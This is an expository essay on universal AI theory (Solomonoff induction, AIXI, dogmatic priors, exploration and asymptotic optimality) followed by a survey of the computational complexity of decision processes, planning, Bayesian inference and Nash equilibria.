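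A more lenient standard allows errors as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. Every method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but the set of these sequences is still *meagre* in the topological sense. Belot explains this with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence, and the second player tries to keep the finished sequence out of the set. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a winning strategy. The second player can win here by always adding a block that contradicts every one of the method's guesses and is at least as long as everything before it. At least half of the guesses so far are then wrong after each of the second player's turns, so the share of errors can't shrink to zero. Belot proves similar results for methods that forecast probabilities, and for computable methods that face only computable sequences.

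Belot uses no averages, so the results can't be criticized for relying on arbitrary weights. But they leave open how often the sequences that defeat a method occur, because a set can be meagre and still have probability 1. For example, there are only countably many computable sequences, so they form a meagre set. Solomonoff's method makes finitely many errors on each, so an agent who is sure that some program prints the sequence can expect to succeed with it. The method is not itself computable, so Belot's result about computable methods doesn't apply to it.

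### From predicting to acting

A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed right, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next, and some may permanently remove options. In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's prior with expected utility to define AIXI, an ideal agent for this situation.

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less. Under *geometric discounting* with a factor of 0.9, for example, each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy π that maximises:

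V(π) = Σ w(e) × V_e(π), summing over all computable environments e.

Here w(e) is the weight of environment e under Solomonoff's prior and V_e(π) is the value of policy π in that environment. After each observation, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of environments that predicted the observation well and lower the others. It also plans ahead, so it will give up some reward now to get information if it expects the information to bring at least as much additional reward later.

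With finitely many actions and observations and this kind of discounting, a best policy always exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider range of utility functions, and finds that these functions need a kind of continuity to guarantee a best policy. For example, if pressing a button at step n is worth 1 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth 0, no policy is best, because pressing it one step later is always worth more.

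*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on the *Legg-Hutter score*, a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. This is true by definition, because the score weights environments by the same prior that AIXI uses to choose its policy. Fixing the prior therefore settles which policy is best in expectation, but not how well that policy does in a particular environment.

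### A choice with no safe experiment

Suppose an agent's first action is to go through one of two one-way doors. In environment A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. Before choosing, the agent observes nothing that distinguishes the two environments.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Expected value if A has probability 0.6 |
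|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy is optimal in both environments. An agent that goes left with probability q gets q on average in A and 1 − q in B, so in at least one of them its regret, relative to the best policy for that environment, is 0.5 or more. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the agent can't compute which environment it is in. It finds out only when it goes through a door, and by then it can no longer use the information.

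A prior settles what to do here. If environment A has probability 0.6, the agent should go left, but it will still get nothing 40% of the time. If both environments are equally likely, all the policies tie. Philosophers call a moral version of this problem cluelessness.

The agent's inability to undo its choice matters more than its ignorance. If it could come back after one step and take the other door, a wrong first choice would lower its value by only 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9. Outside information would also help. If A and B are equally likely, a sign that is right 90% of the time would raise the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.9. Someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom often has such information, because other people have already tried it.

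### Over all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal

When no policy is best everywhere, policies can still be compared by whether they are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments, so in that class the criterion can't rule out bad policies or give a reason to prefer AIXI.

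Suppose a rival policy beats ours in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct another environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes our policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good as ours in every environment. The new environment is computable even if our policy isn't, because a program for it only needs to store one finite history and one action. A policy of doing nothing is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is a policy of always doing something AIXI wouldn't do. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that this still holds when the class is restricted to environments with finitely many hidden states.

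The proof works because, for every policy, the class includes an environment designed to reward that policy's particular choices. A driver in a city probably doesn't face such a broad class. If one route is slower than another on every plausible day, the driver can rule it out without knowing which of those days it is.

### Priors that stop an agent from exploring

Leike and Hutter's other main result is about the choice of prior. For any computable policy, however poor, they add to the prior the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. They call the new prior a *dogmatic prior*. As long as the agent obeys, the added hypothesis makes the same predictions as the rest of the prior, so no observation can lower its probability. If it starts with ten times the weight of everything else, its probability stays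 at 10/11. The agent then expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from deviating, and it will obey for as long as it expects more than that from obeying.

In one example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy is right about every third bit. An agent with the corresponding dogmatic prior sticks to this policy and averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. The prior keeps the agent on the policy unless the agent cares only about the next reward.

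Leike and Hutter call dogmatic priors unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural prior would be. A dogmatic prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, and it corresponds to using Solomonoff's rule with an unusual programming language. Requiring that the unusual language can run ordinary programs with a short translator doesn't rule it out, because 4 extra bits are enough in the example above. Markus Müller tried to define a natural programming language mathematically, but his attempt also failed.

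Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors for a predictor, but it can make an agent choose badly for its whole lifetime. This is because a predictor finds out about each of its mistakes, while an agent that never tries an alternative gets no evidence about it. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but perhaps not of the ones it avoids. The Legg-Hutter score is also sensitive to the choice of language. With a suitable one, the policy of doing nothing gets close to the highest possible score.

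An agent can also stop exploring under a much more ordinary prior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe a choice between a safe action that always pays 1/2 and a risky one that pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the risky action will never pay, and a 1/4 chance that it pays from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the beginning and then returning to the safe one if it fails is worth:

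0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

This is better than 0.5, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.456, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent will miss half of the possible reward forever. Its decision is still correct given its beliefs, because the gain is too unlikely to justify giving up reward to check.

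### Which kinds of long-run success are possible

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Whether extra exploration works depends on the standard of success, and *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

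They prove that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in every computable environment if the discount rates are computable. Suppose that in one environment "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because these lower its value. A second environment behaves identically up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps choosing "down". An agent following the policy never makes such a run, so it never discovers the difference and stays at least 1/4 below the best possible value.

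They say in their summary that no agent can meet the strong standard, but their proof relies on the agent eventually stopping exploration. An agent that explores at random need not stop. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, exploration becomes ever rarer but never ends. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used random exploration to build an agent that meets the strong standard in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as it doesn't become more far-sighted with age. The more information this agent expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to explore. Its prior contains only a finite amount of information to gain, so its exploration gradually fades away.

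Weak optimality is also hard to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter give a policy that achieves it in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. The policy acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits its observations, and occasionally explores in random bursts that get longer over time. They also prove that no policy is even weakly optimal in one case where the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, because checking for distant rewards takes up too much of the agent's life.

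Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal. An environment can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 only for actions the policy doesn't choose, much as Putnam's sequence contradicts every prediction. They don't find this too worrying, because such an environment has to be about as complex as the policy, and the world mostly doesn't seem adversarial. It might be a problem if the environment contains other agents that are learning.

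Optimal behaviour is easier to achieve in smaller classes of environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) shows that, for a finite set of environments, an agent that acts on the most favourable possibility still open to it eventually acts optimally at every step. If the environments are deterministic, the agent either gets the outcome it predicted or rules out a possibility, which can happen only finitely many times. An agent that maximises expected value can fail to become optimal even in this setting, despite giving every environment positive prior probability.

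The newest result concerns an agent that doesn't model its environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an agent that predicts only the total reward that will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but chooses at random a small fraction of the time. They prove that its value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best available. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem requires random choices on no more than one step in a thousand. It also requires the agent to start with some belief in the correct prediction rule. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the correct rule depends on what the agent will do. Kim and Lee show that it can hold if the agent has access to a particular kind of *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can.

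### What long-run optimality ignores

All of these standards compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no action there would do better. In the two-door example, going left and going right are both asymptotically optimal in both environments. The theorems don't overcome the difficulty in that example because they don't count the loss.

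Exploration can destroy or incapacitate an agent. The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues assumes that the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward for ever, and shows that a strongly optimal agent must then try everything it can again and again. If it gave up on some course of action, it would miss the maximum reward in a computable environment where one more try would bring that reward for ever. Suppose one of the things it keeps trying has a 1% chance of destroying it each time. Its chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving an unlimited number is zero. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

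One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He was obviously right not to test this, even though he may have missed an enormous benefit. By the same reasoning, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring might be sensible. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert, when it expects to learn something from the mentor's choice. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to ask. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and the agent is only as safe as its mentor, but it can use what the mentor already knows about which actions to avoid.

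### How far AIXI is from computable

No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine how far those choices are from being computable. Some uncomputable quantities are *limit computable*, which means that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem is limit computable because an algorithm can guess that a program will run forever and change the guess if the program stops. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of perfect agency should at least be limit computable, because otherwise no practical method can approach it.

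AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, fails this test for two reasons. If two actions have exactly the same value, the agent can take either, but an algorithm can refine its estimates of the two values forever without establishing that they are equal. The original definition of value also counts only futures in which the environment never ends. Leike and Hutter adjust that definition and accept an action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and this version is limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable agent that explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal.

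Limit computability isn't much use to an agent with a deadline, because the agent never knows how good its current guess is. *From AGI to ASI* is more optimistic. It says that existing approximations, though still impractical, suggest that scores on the Legg-Hutter measure can keep improving with more computing power and data.

Most of this difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. Leike and Hutter's results imply that if the agent knows which computable environment it is in, an ordinary algorithm can find an action within any chosen margin of the best, although it may take impossibly long.

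## How hard it is to compute the best action in a fully described problem

If an agent knows every probability and reward in its environment, finding the best policy is purely a matter of calculation. A laptop can solve some of these problems in a fraction of a second, while others can't be solved by any program. Chance alone adds little difficulty. Most of the difficulty comes from states that are too numerous to list, states the agent can't see, and other agents making their own choices.

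### Planning backwards when the state is visible

A *Markov decision process* has a list of states, a list of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The agent always sees the current state.

For example, a van is either good or worn, and each day its owner can run it or repair it. Running a good van earns 10, but there is a 50% chance it will be worn the next day. Running a worn van earns 4, and it stays worn. A repair earns nothing and guarantees a good van the next day.

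*Dynamic programming*, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, starts with the last day and works backwards. Each entry in this table is the total the owner can expect from taking that action now and choosing the best action each day afterwards.

| Days left | Good van: run | Good van: repair | Worn van: run | Worn van: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
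| 2 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 23.5 | 17 | 14 | 17 |

On the last day a repair is pointless, so a good van is worth 10 and a worn one 4. With two days left, running a good van earns 10 today and leaves a van worth 10 or 4 tomorrow, for an average total of 17. Running a worn van on both days earns 8, but repairing it today and running it tomorrow earns 10. So the owner should repair a worn van unless it is the last day.

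There are 64 ways to assign an action to each condition of the van on each of the three days, but the table has only 12 entries. In a larger problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 50 days, there are 10^5,000 possible assignments but only 50,000 entries, and each entry averages over at most 100 next states. Dynamic programming can skip nearly all the assignments because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

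If the process never ends and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ, there is no last day to start from. The value V(s) of each state s instead has to satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), summing over next states s′.

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to run a good van and repair a worn one. Under this policy, a good van is worth about 68.97 and a worn one about 62.07.

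This equation can also be written as a *linear program*, which is a problem of finding the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum of unknowns while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits. Here the unknowns are the values of the states. Each value must be at least as large as what every action available in that state would give, and the solution is the smallest values that meet these conditions. There is one unknown for each state and one inequality for each pair of a state and an action, so the van problem has two unknowns and four inequalities.

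Fully observed decision processes can be solved in polynomial time because they can be written as linear programs, for which Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time algorithm in 1979. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that these decision processes are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed up the solution dramatically.

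### What the 2026 algorithm for linear programs adds

Khachiyan's guarantee is *weakly polynomial*. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of bits needed to write the data down. If a fleet owner replaced a probability of 0.5 with 0.4973118, the algorithm might need more steps, even though the number of vans and actions stayed the same.

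A *strongly polynomial* algorithm avoids this. Its number of arithmetic operations and comparisons is at most a polynomial in the count of input numbers, however many digits those numbers have, and the numbers that appear during the calculation do not become too long (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026). *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, the paper that gives this definition, on 20 October 2026 described the existence of such an algorithm for all linear programs as an outstanding open question. Stephen Smale had listed it among the great challenges for the 21st century. OpenAI answered the question on 24 November with such an algorithm, which Kalai (2026) lists alongside two other advances in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

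For decision processes, the new algorithm gives a better bound on the number of steps but doesn't make any previously intractable process tractable. Dadush and colleagues name discounted decision processes as a class that already had strongly polynomial algorithms. The earlier guarantee, due to Yinyu Ye, applies when the discount factor γ is fixed, because the bound on the number of steps grows with 1/(1 − γ). That quantity is 10 when γ is 0.9 and a million when γ is 0.999999, which has only six decimal digits. The new algorithm works for every linear program, so it covers every discount factor with a number of steps that depends only on how many states and actions there are.

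The usual method in practice is *policy iteration*, which calculates a policy's value, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. Suppose it starts with the policy "always run the van", under which a worn van is worth 40 and a good one about 50.9. Repairing the worn van would be worth 0.9 × 50.9, or about 45.8, so the method switches to repairing, and the resulting policy is the best one. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) cites a proof from the same year that policy iteration isn't strongly polynomial in general, even when nothing in the problem is random.

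The *simplex method* for linear programs has a similar weakness. The values that satisfy all the inequalities form a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner. OpenAI also proved that on some solids the shortest route between two corners has more edges than any polynomial allows, so a simplex method that visits only exact corners can't always be fast. Huiberts sees little practical relevance in this because the smallest such solid OpenAI constructed has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and because slightly shifting the limits in the inequalities gives versions of the method that provably run in polynomial time. *Interior point methods* approach the best corner through the inside of the solid, but Dadush and colleagues cite linear programs on which no such method that follows the standard kind of path can be strongly polynomial. Yet linear programs have a strongly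 polynomial algorithm, so a proof that the leading methods are slow doesn't show that the problem itself is hard.

### States described by facts

All these guarantees are polynomial in the number of states and assume that the states have been listed individually. Planners usually describe a state by which facts are true. A list of 40 facts, each true or false, takes half a page but describes 2^40 states, about a trillion.

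A problem with a short description can also require a very long plan. In one puzzle, every switch in a row is off at the start, and the goal is to turn them all on. Each switch has a button that works only if that switch is off and all the earlier ones are on. Pressing it turns that switch on and the earlier ones off. Three switches take seven presses, because the only press allowed at each step adds one to the binary number the row represents. Forty switches take 2^40 − 1 presses, or about 35,000 years at one per second.

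Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete* when each action has a certain outcome and a list of facts describes each state. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and at least as hard as every other problem in it, including every problem in NP.

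A planner can save memory by trying each possible state as the halfway point between the start and the goal, then splitting each half in the same way. Forty splits reduce a plan of up to 2^40 actions to single actions, so the planner needs to store only about 40 states at once, although it may take an enormous amount of time. Planning problems can also describe computations, because facts can represent the contents of a computer's memory and actions can represent its instructions. A fast planner could therefore predict the result of any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory.

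Bylander found that this remains true even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Planning becomes easy if actions never make a fact false and never require one to be false. The planner can then keep taking every available action until no new facts become true, which takes at most one round per fact. This doesn't work in the switch puzzle because turning later switches on turns earlier ones off.

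Nearly all complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that planning with visible states, a short description and uncertain effects is complete for exponential time. That class provably contains problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so this kind of planning has no polynomial-time algorithm either. Dynamic programming still works on these planning problems, but it may have to fill in an exponentially long table.

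### Hidden states and the growth of policies

Suppose the van's owner can't see whether the van is worn, but each day hears either a rattle or nothing. This is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, and the owner's policy now has to depend on everything heard so far. The policy is a tree, with one action for the first day, two for the second (one for a rattle and one for silence), four for the third and eight for the fourth.

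| Days | Decisions in the tree | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 2^15 = 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | 2^31 = 2,147,483,648 |
| 6 | 63 | 2^63, about 9.2 billion billion |

If the owner could see the van's condition, five days would require ten decisions and allow 1,024 policies. But a large number of policies doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since dynamic programming easily handles the problem with 10^5,000 assignments. The owner can also summarize the history as the probability that the van is good. This probability, called a *belief*, contains everything in the history that matters for future choices. If a worn van rattles on 80% of days and a good one on 20%, and the owner starts with a belief of 0.5, one rattle lowers it to 0.2. However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number that might come up can multiply each day.

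Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the states are fully listed and there are no more steps than states, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their proof starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem about a list of logical conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "x is true or y is false". The agent sets the first variable, a coin sets the second, the agent sees the result and sets the third, and so on. The question is whether the agent can guarantee that every condition holds, however the coins fall.

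To turn it into a decision process, they pick one of the conditions at random at the start and hide the choice from the agent. The hidden state records which condition was picked, which variable comes next and whether the condition has been met so far. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end if the condition has been met. Because the agent can't see which condition was picked, it is sure of the reward only if its policy satisfies every condition for every sequence of coin tosses. If it could see the choice, it would only have to try to satisfy that one condition. The whole increase in difficulty comes from hiding the state, since dynamic programming would solve the visible version almost immediately. With 100 conditions and 50 variables, for example, there are only about 10,000 states.

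The problem is a little easier for an agent that sees nothing. Its policy is then a fixed sequence of actions, which takes only polynomial time to write down and evaluate. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this version is NP-complete.

### Hidden states and no time limit

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem becomes undecidable if there is no limit on the plan's length. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They relied on an earlier result about machines that have a fixed, finite memory and can toss coins. It is undecidable whether such a machine accepts some string of letters with a probability above the threshold.

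That earlier result rests on the halting problem. A string of letters can describe a program's whole computation, with numbers written as repeated letters, so that three is "aaa". To check the description, the checker has to confirm that each number is copied correctly from one step to the next. A fixed memory can't count arbitrarily high, but a coin-tossing test by Rūsiņš Freivalds gets around this. Say the string has n copies of "a" followed by m copies of "b", and let p be the probability that the coin lands heads. The checker looks for two rare signals:

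- For the "different" signal, it picks "a" or "b" at random and tosses two coins for each copy of that letter. All of them land heads with probability (p^(2n) + p^(2m)) / 2.
- For the "same" signal, it tosses one coin for every letter of either kind. All of them land heads with probability p^(n+m).

If n and m are equal, the two signals are equally likely. With a fair coin and n = m = 3, each has probability 1/64. If n = 3 and m = 4, "different" has probability 5/512 and "same" has probability 4/512, so "different" is 1.25 times as likely. A coin biased toward tails makes this ratio much larger. If it lands heads once in 2,000 tosses on average, any difference between n and m makes "different" at least 1,000 times as likely as "same". The checker only has to remember whether all the coins so far have landed heads.

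Both signals are extremely rare, but the string can repeat the computation as often as needed. Suppose the checker waits for ten passes that each give exactly one signal, and rejects the string if all ten are "different". It then wrongly rejects the string with probability about 1/1,024 when the two numbers are equal, and correctly rejects it with probability at least 99% when they are unequal. A full computation involves many comparisons, which the complete proof combines. If the program halts, a long enough string describing its computation is very likely to pass, but if it never halts, every string presented as a halting computation contains an error and will probably fail.

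The last step is to let the agent write the string. Each action adds a letter, the hidden state is the checker's memory, and the agent succeeds if the checker accepts. A plan that probably succeeds exists if and only if the program halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether such a plan exists would solve the halting problem. Approximation is also ruled out, because no algorithm can always distinguish a problem in which some plan nearly always succeeds from one in which every plan nearly always fails.

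Neither hidden states nor an endless future alone makes the problem undecidable. The owner who can see the van's condition has a simple best policy for an endless future, and an agent with hidden states and a deadline could in principle search every tree. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that when both features are present, it is undecidable whether any policy's value exceeds a given threshold, even if future rewards are discounted. With discounting, however, an algorithm can approximate the best value as closely as desired, because rewards in the distant future hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps makes up less than 1% of the total available, so the agent can ignore it and search trees of depth 44, although there are 2^(2^44 − 1) of them with two actions and two observations.

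### The cost of working out what to believe

Updating a belief about the van takes a few multiplications, and when every state is listed, the work grows only with the square of the number of states. Updating beliefs about many connected facts is much harder. A *Bayesian network* describes such facts by giving each one's probability conditional on a few others, so a doctor might link 50 diseases and symptoms without listing all 2^50 combinations.

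Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A network can have 50 variables, each set by a fair coin, and a final fact that is true exactly when the variables satisfy every condition on a list. The probability of the final fact is the number of satisfying combinations divided by 2^50, so anyone who could calculate it exactly would know whether all the conditions can be met together and in how many ways.

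Approximation helps with some questions. To estimate how often the final fact is true, a program can toss the coins 10,000 times and count. The standard error of the estimate is at most half a percentage point, however large the network is. But an agent usually needs the probability of a fact given what it has observed. If the observation had a prior probability of 2^−50, the program would need around a million billion runs to produce one case that matches it.

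Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can estimate every conditional probability with an error below 1/2, an accuracy barely better than always answering 1/2. Such a method could find a combination that satisfies every condition, if there is one. It would start by estimating the probability that the first variable is true, given that the final fact is true. If the estimate is above 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some satisfying combination makes the variable true. If the estimate is 1/2 or less, the real probability is below one, so some satisfying combination makes it false. Fixing each variable accordingly before moving to the next gives a full combination after 50 estimates, and checking it is easy.

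The proof relies on some facts following from others with certainty. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast randomised method for approximating probabilities in networks where no conditional probability is close to 0 and the agent has observed only a few facts. Exact calculation is also fast when the links between facts form no loops. So whether a doctor can calculate what to believe depends partly on how the diseases and symptoms are connected.

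### When other agents are choosing too

In the problems so far, the agent was the only one with goals. When another person is also choosing, there may be no best action until we know what that person will do. Suppose a driver decides whether to pay 4 for parking while an inspector decides whether to check. A driver caught without paying loses 20. Checking costs the inspector 2, and catching someone brings in 10. If the inspector always checks, the driver should pay. But if the driver always pays, the inspector shouldn't check, and then the driver shouldn't pay.

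Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. At this game's equilibrium, the inspector checks 20% of the time and the driver skips payment 20% of the time. Not paying then costs the driver an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4, the same as paying. Checking brings the inspector an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as checking costs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

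An equilibrium does not always identify a player's best action. When a game has several equilibria, playing one's part in one of them may be a mistake if the other players are following a different one. Finding strategies that are best replies to each other is difficult, but finding the best reply to expected behavior can be easy. A driver who expects the inspector to check half the time should pay, and can work this out by comparing the average cost of paying with the average cost of not paying.

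The difficulty depends on how the players' interests are related. If one player's gain is always the other's loss and a table lists all the payoffs, a linear program finds an equilibrium. A similar result now exists for *stochastic games* in which two opponents take turns moving through visible states with some element of chance. For decades, theorists could quickly verify a solution to these games but did not know how to find one quickly. Kalai includes a polynomial-time algorithm for them among the advances of November 2026.

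An opponent of this kind can also represent uncertainty. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent knows the probabilities only within limits and plans for the worst case. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers both these problems and turn-based games. For the games, it uses a method that fixes one player's strategy, finds the opponent's best reply, improves the first player's strategy and repeats.

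Finding the best action can be hard even when everyone involved wants the same thing. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied two teammates who share a goal but make different observations and can't communicate them to each other. Even when the task has a deadline, finding their best joint policy provably takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. Each teammate has to plan for everything the other might have seen.

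### A search for the end of a line

Most games mix conflict and agreement. NP-hardness is poorly suited to describing how hard it is to find an equilibrium in them, because it usually comes from the difficulty of deciding whether a solution exists, and Nash proved that an equilibrium always does. In 1994, Papadimitriou introduced the class *PPAD* for problems where a particular kind of argument guarantees that a solution exists.

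The standard example is End-of-a-Line. It involves a huge number of points, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. We are given a point with an arrow going out but none coming in, so it is the start of a line. Since there are finitely many points, the line has to end somewhere. The task is to find that end, or the start or end of any other line. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) defines the problem using two small circuits, one that calculates the next point on a line and one that calculates the previous point. Circuits that take 50 bits can describe lines through 2^50 points, so following the arrows might take a million billion steps.

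A problem is in PPAD if a fast procedure can translate it into End-of-a-Line, and *PPAD-complete* if a fast procedure can also translate End-of-a-Line into it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended this to games with only two players. The Lemke-Howson algorithm, from the 1960s, finds an exact equilibrium by following such a line, but can take exponentially many steps.

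Games can encode these searches because they can encode *fixed points*, which are inputs that a function leaves unchanged. Rubinstein describes a game in which Alice and Bob each choose a point. Alice wants hers to match Bob's, and Bob wants his to match f applied to Alice's. If f(x) = 1 − x/2, both are satisfied only when each chooses 2/3, because f(2/3) = 2/3. With a more complicated f, the players can reach equilibrium only by solving a difficult equation.

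PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If P equals NP, every PPAD problem is easy, but PPAD problems might all be easy even if P and NP differ. The main evidence that they are hard is that nobody has found a fast way to reach the end of the line, and that an algorithm that can only look up a point's neighbours provably needs exponentially many lookups.

### Settling for a nearly stable outcome

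People might settle for an approximate equilibrium. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player in an *ε-approximate* equilibrium can gain more than ε on average by changing strategy. Two players can reach ε = 1/2 in three steps. The first player picks any action, the second picks a best reply to it, and the first picks a best reply to that. The first player then mixes their two actions equally, while the second always plays theirs. Each player is making a best reply at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2. The smallest ε that a known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees for two players is now about 0.3095, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

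Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a slower method in 2003 that works for any ε. Suppose we know an exact equilibrium in which a player mixes a thousand actions. We draw a sample of actions from that mix and have the player choose evenly among them. An opponent's average payoffs against the sample are close to those against the full mix, for the same reason that a poll can represent a whole country. With n actions per player, a sample of about (log n)/ε² is large enough for all n of the opponent's averages to be accurate at once. We don't know the exact equilibrium, but since one exists, some small sample must work. An algorithm can try every possible sample, which takes a number of steps of the order of:

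n^(O(log n / ε²)).

The O allows for a constant multiple. For a fixed ε, this growth is *quasipolynomial*, faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. Ignoring constants, a game with 1,024 actions would take 1,024^10, or 2^100, steps, compared with 2^30 for n³ and 2^1,024 for 2^n. Halving ε multiplies the exponent by four.

Rubinstein proved that for some fixed ε this running time is nearly the best possible, assuming that End-of-a-Line takes exponential time (*ETH for PPAD*). The proof converts a line problem of size n into a game with about N = 2^√n actions per player. A problem of size 100 becomes a game with roughly 2^10 actions, and the 2^100 steps that the line problem is assumed to need equal N^10, or N^(log N). A much faster algorithm for the game would therefore solve the line problem faster than the assumption allows. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) point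 out in *PURE-CIRCUIT* that Rubinstein couldn't simply prove the approximate problem PPAD-hard, because it has a quasipolynomial algorithm and every problem in PPAD would then have one too.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 did not refute ETH for PPAD. Deng and colleagues explain that the new 3-SAT algorithms reduce the exponent only by a factor that is a power of a logarithm, and the original form of ETH for PPAD already allows reductions of that size.

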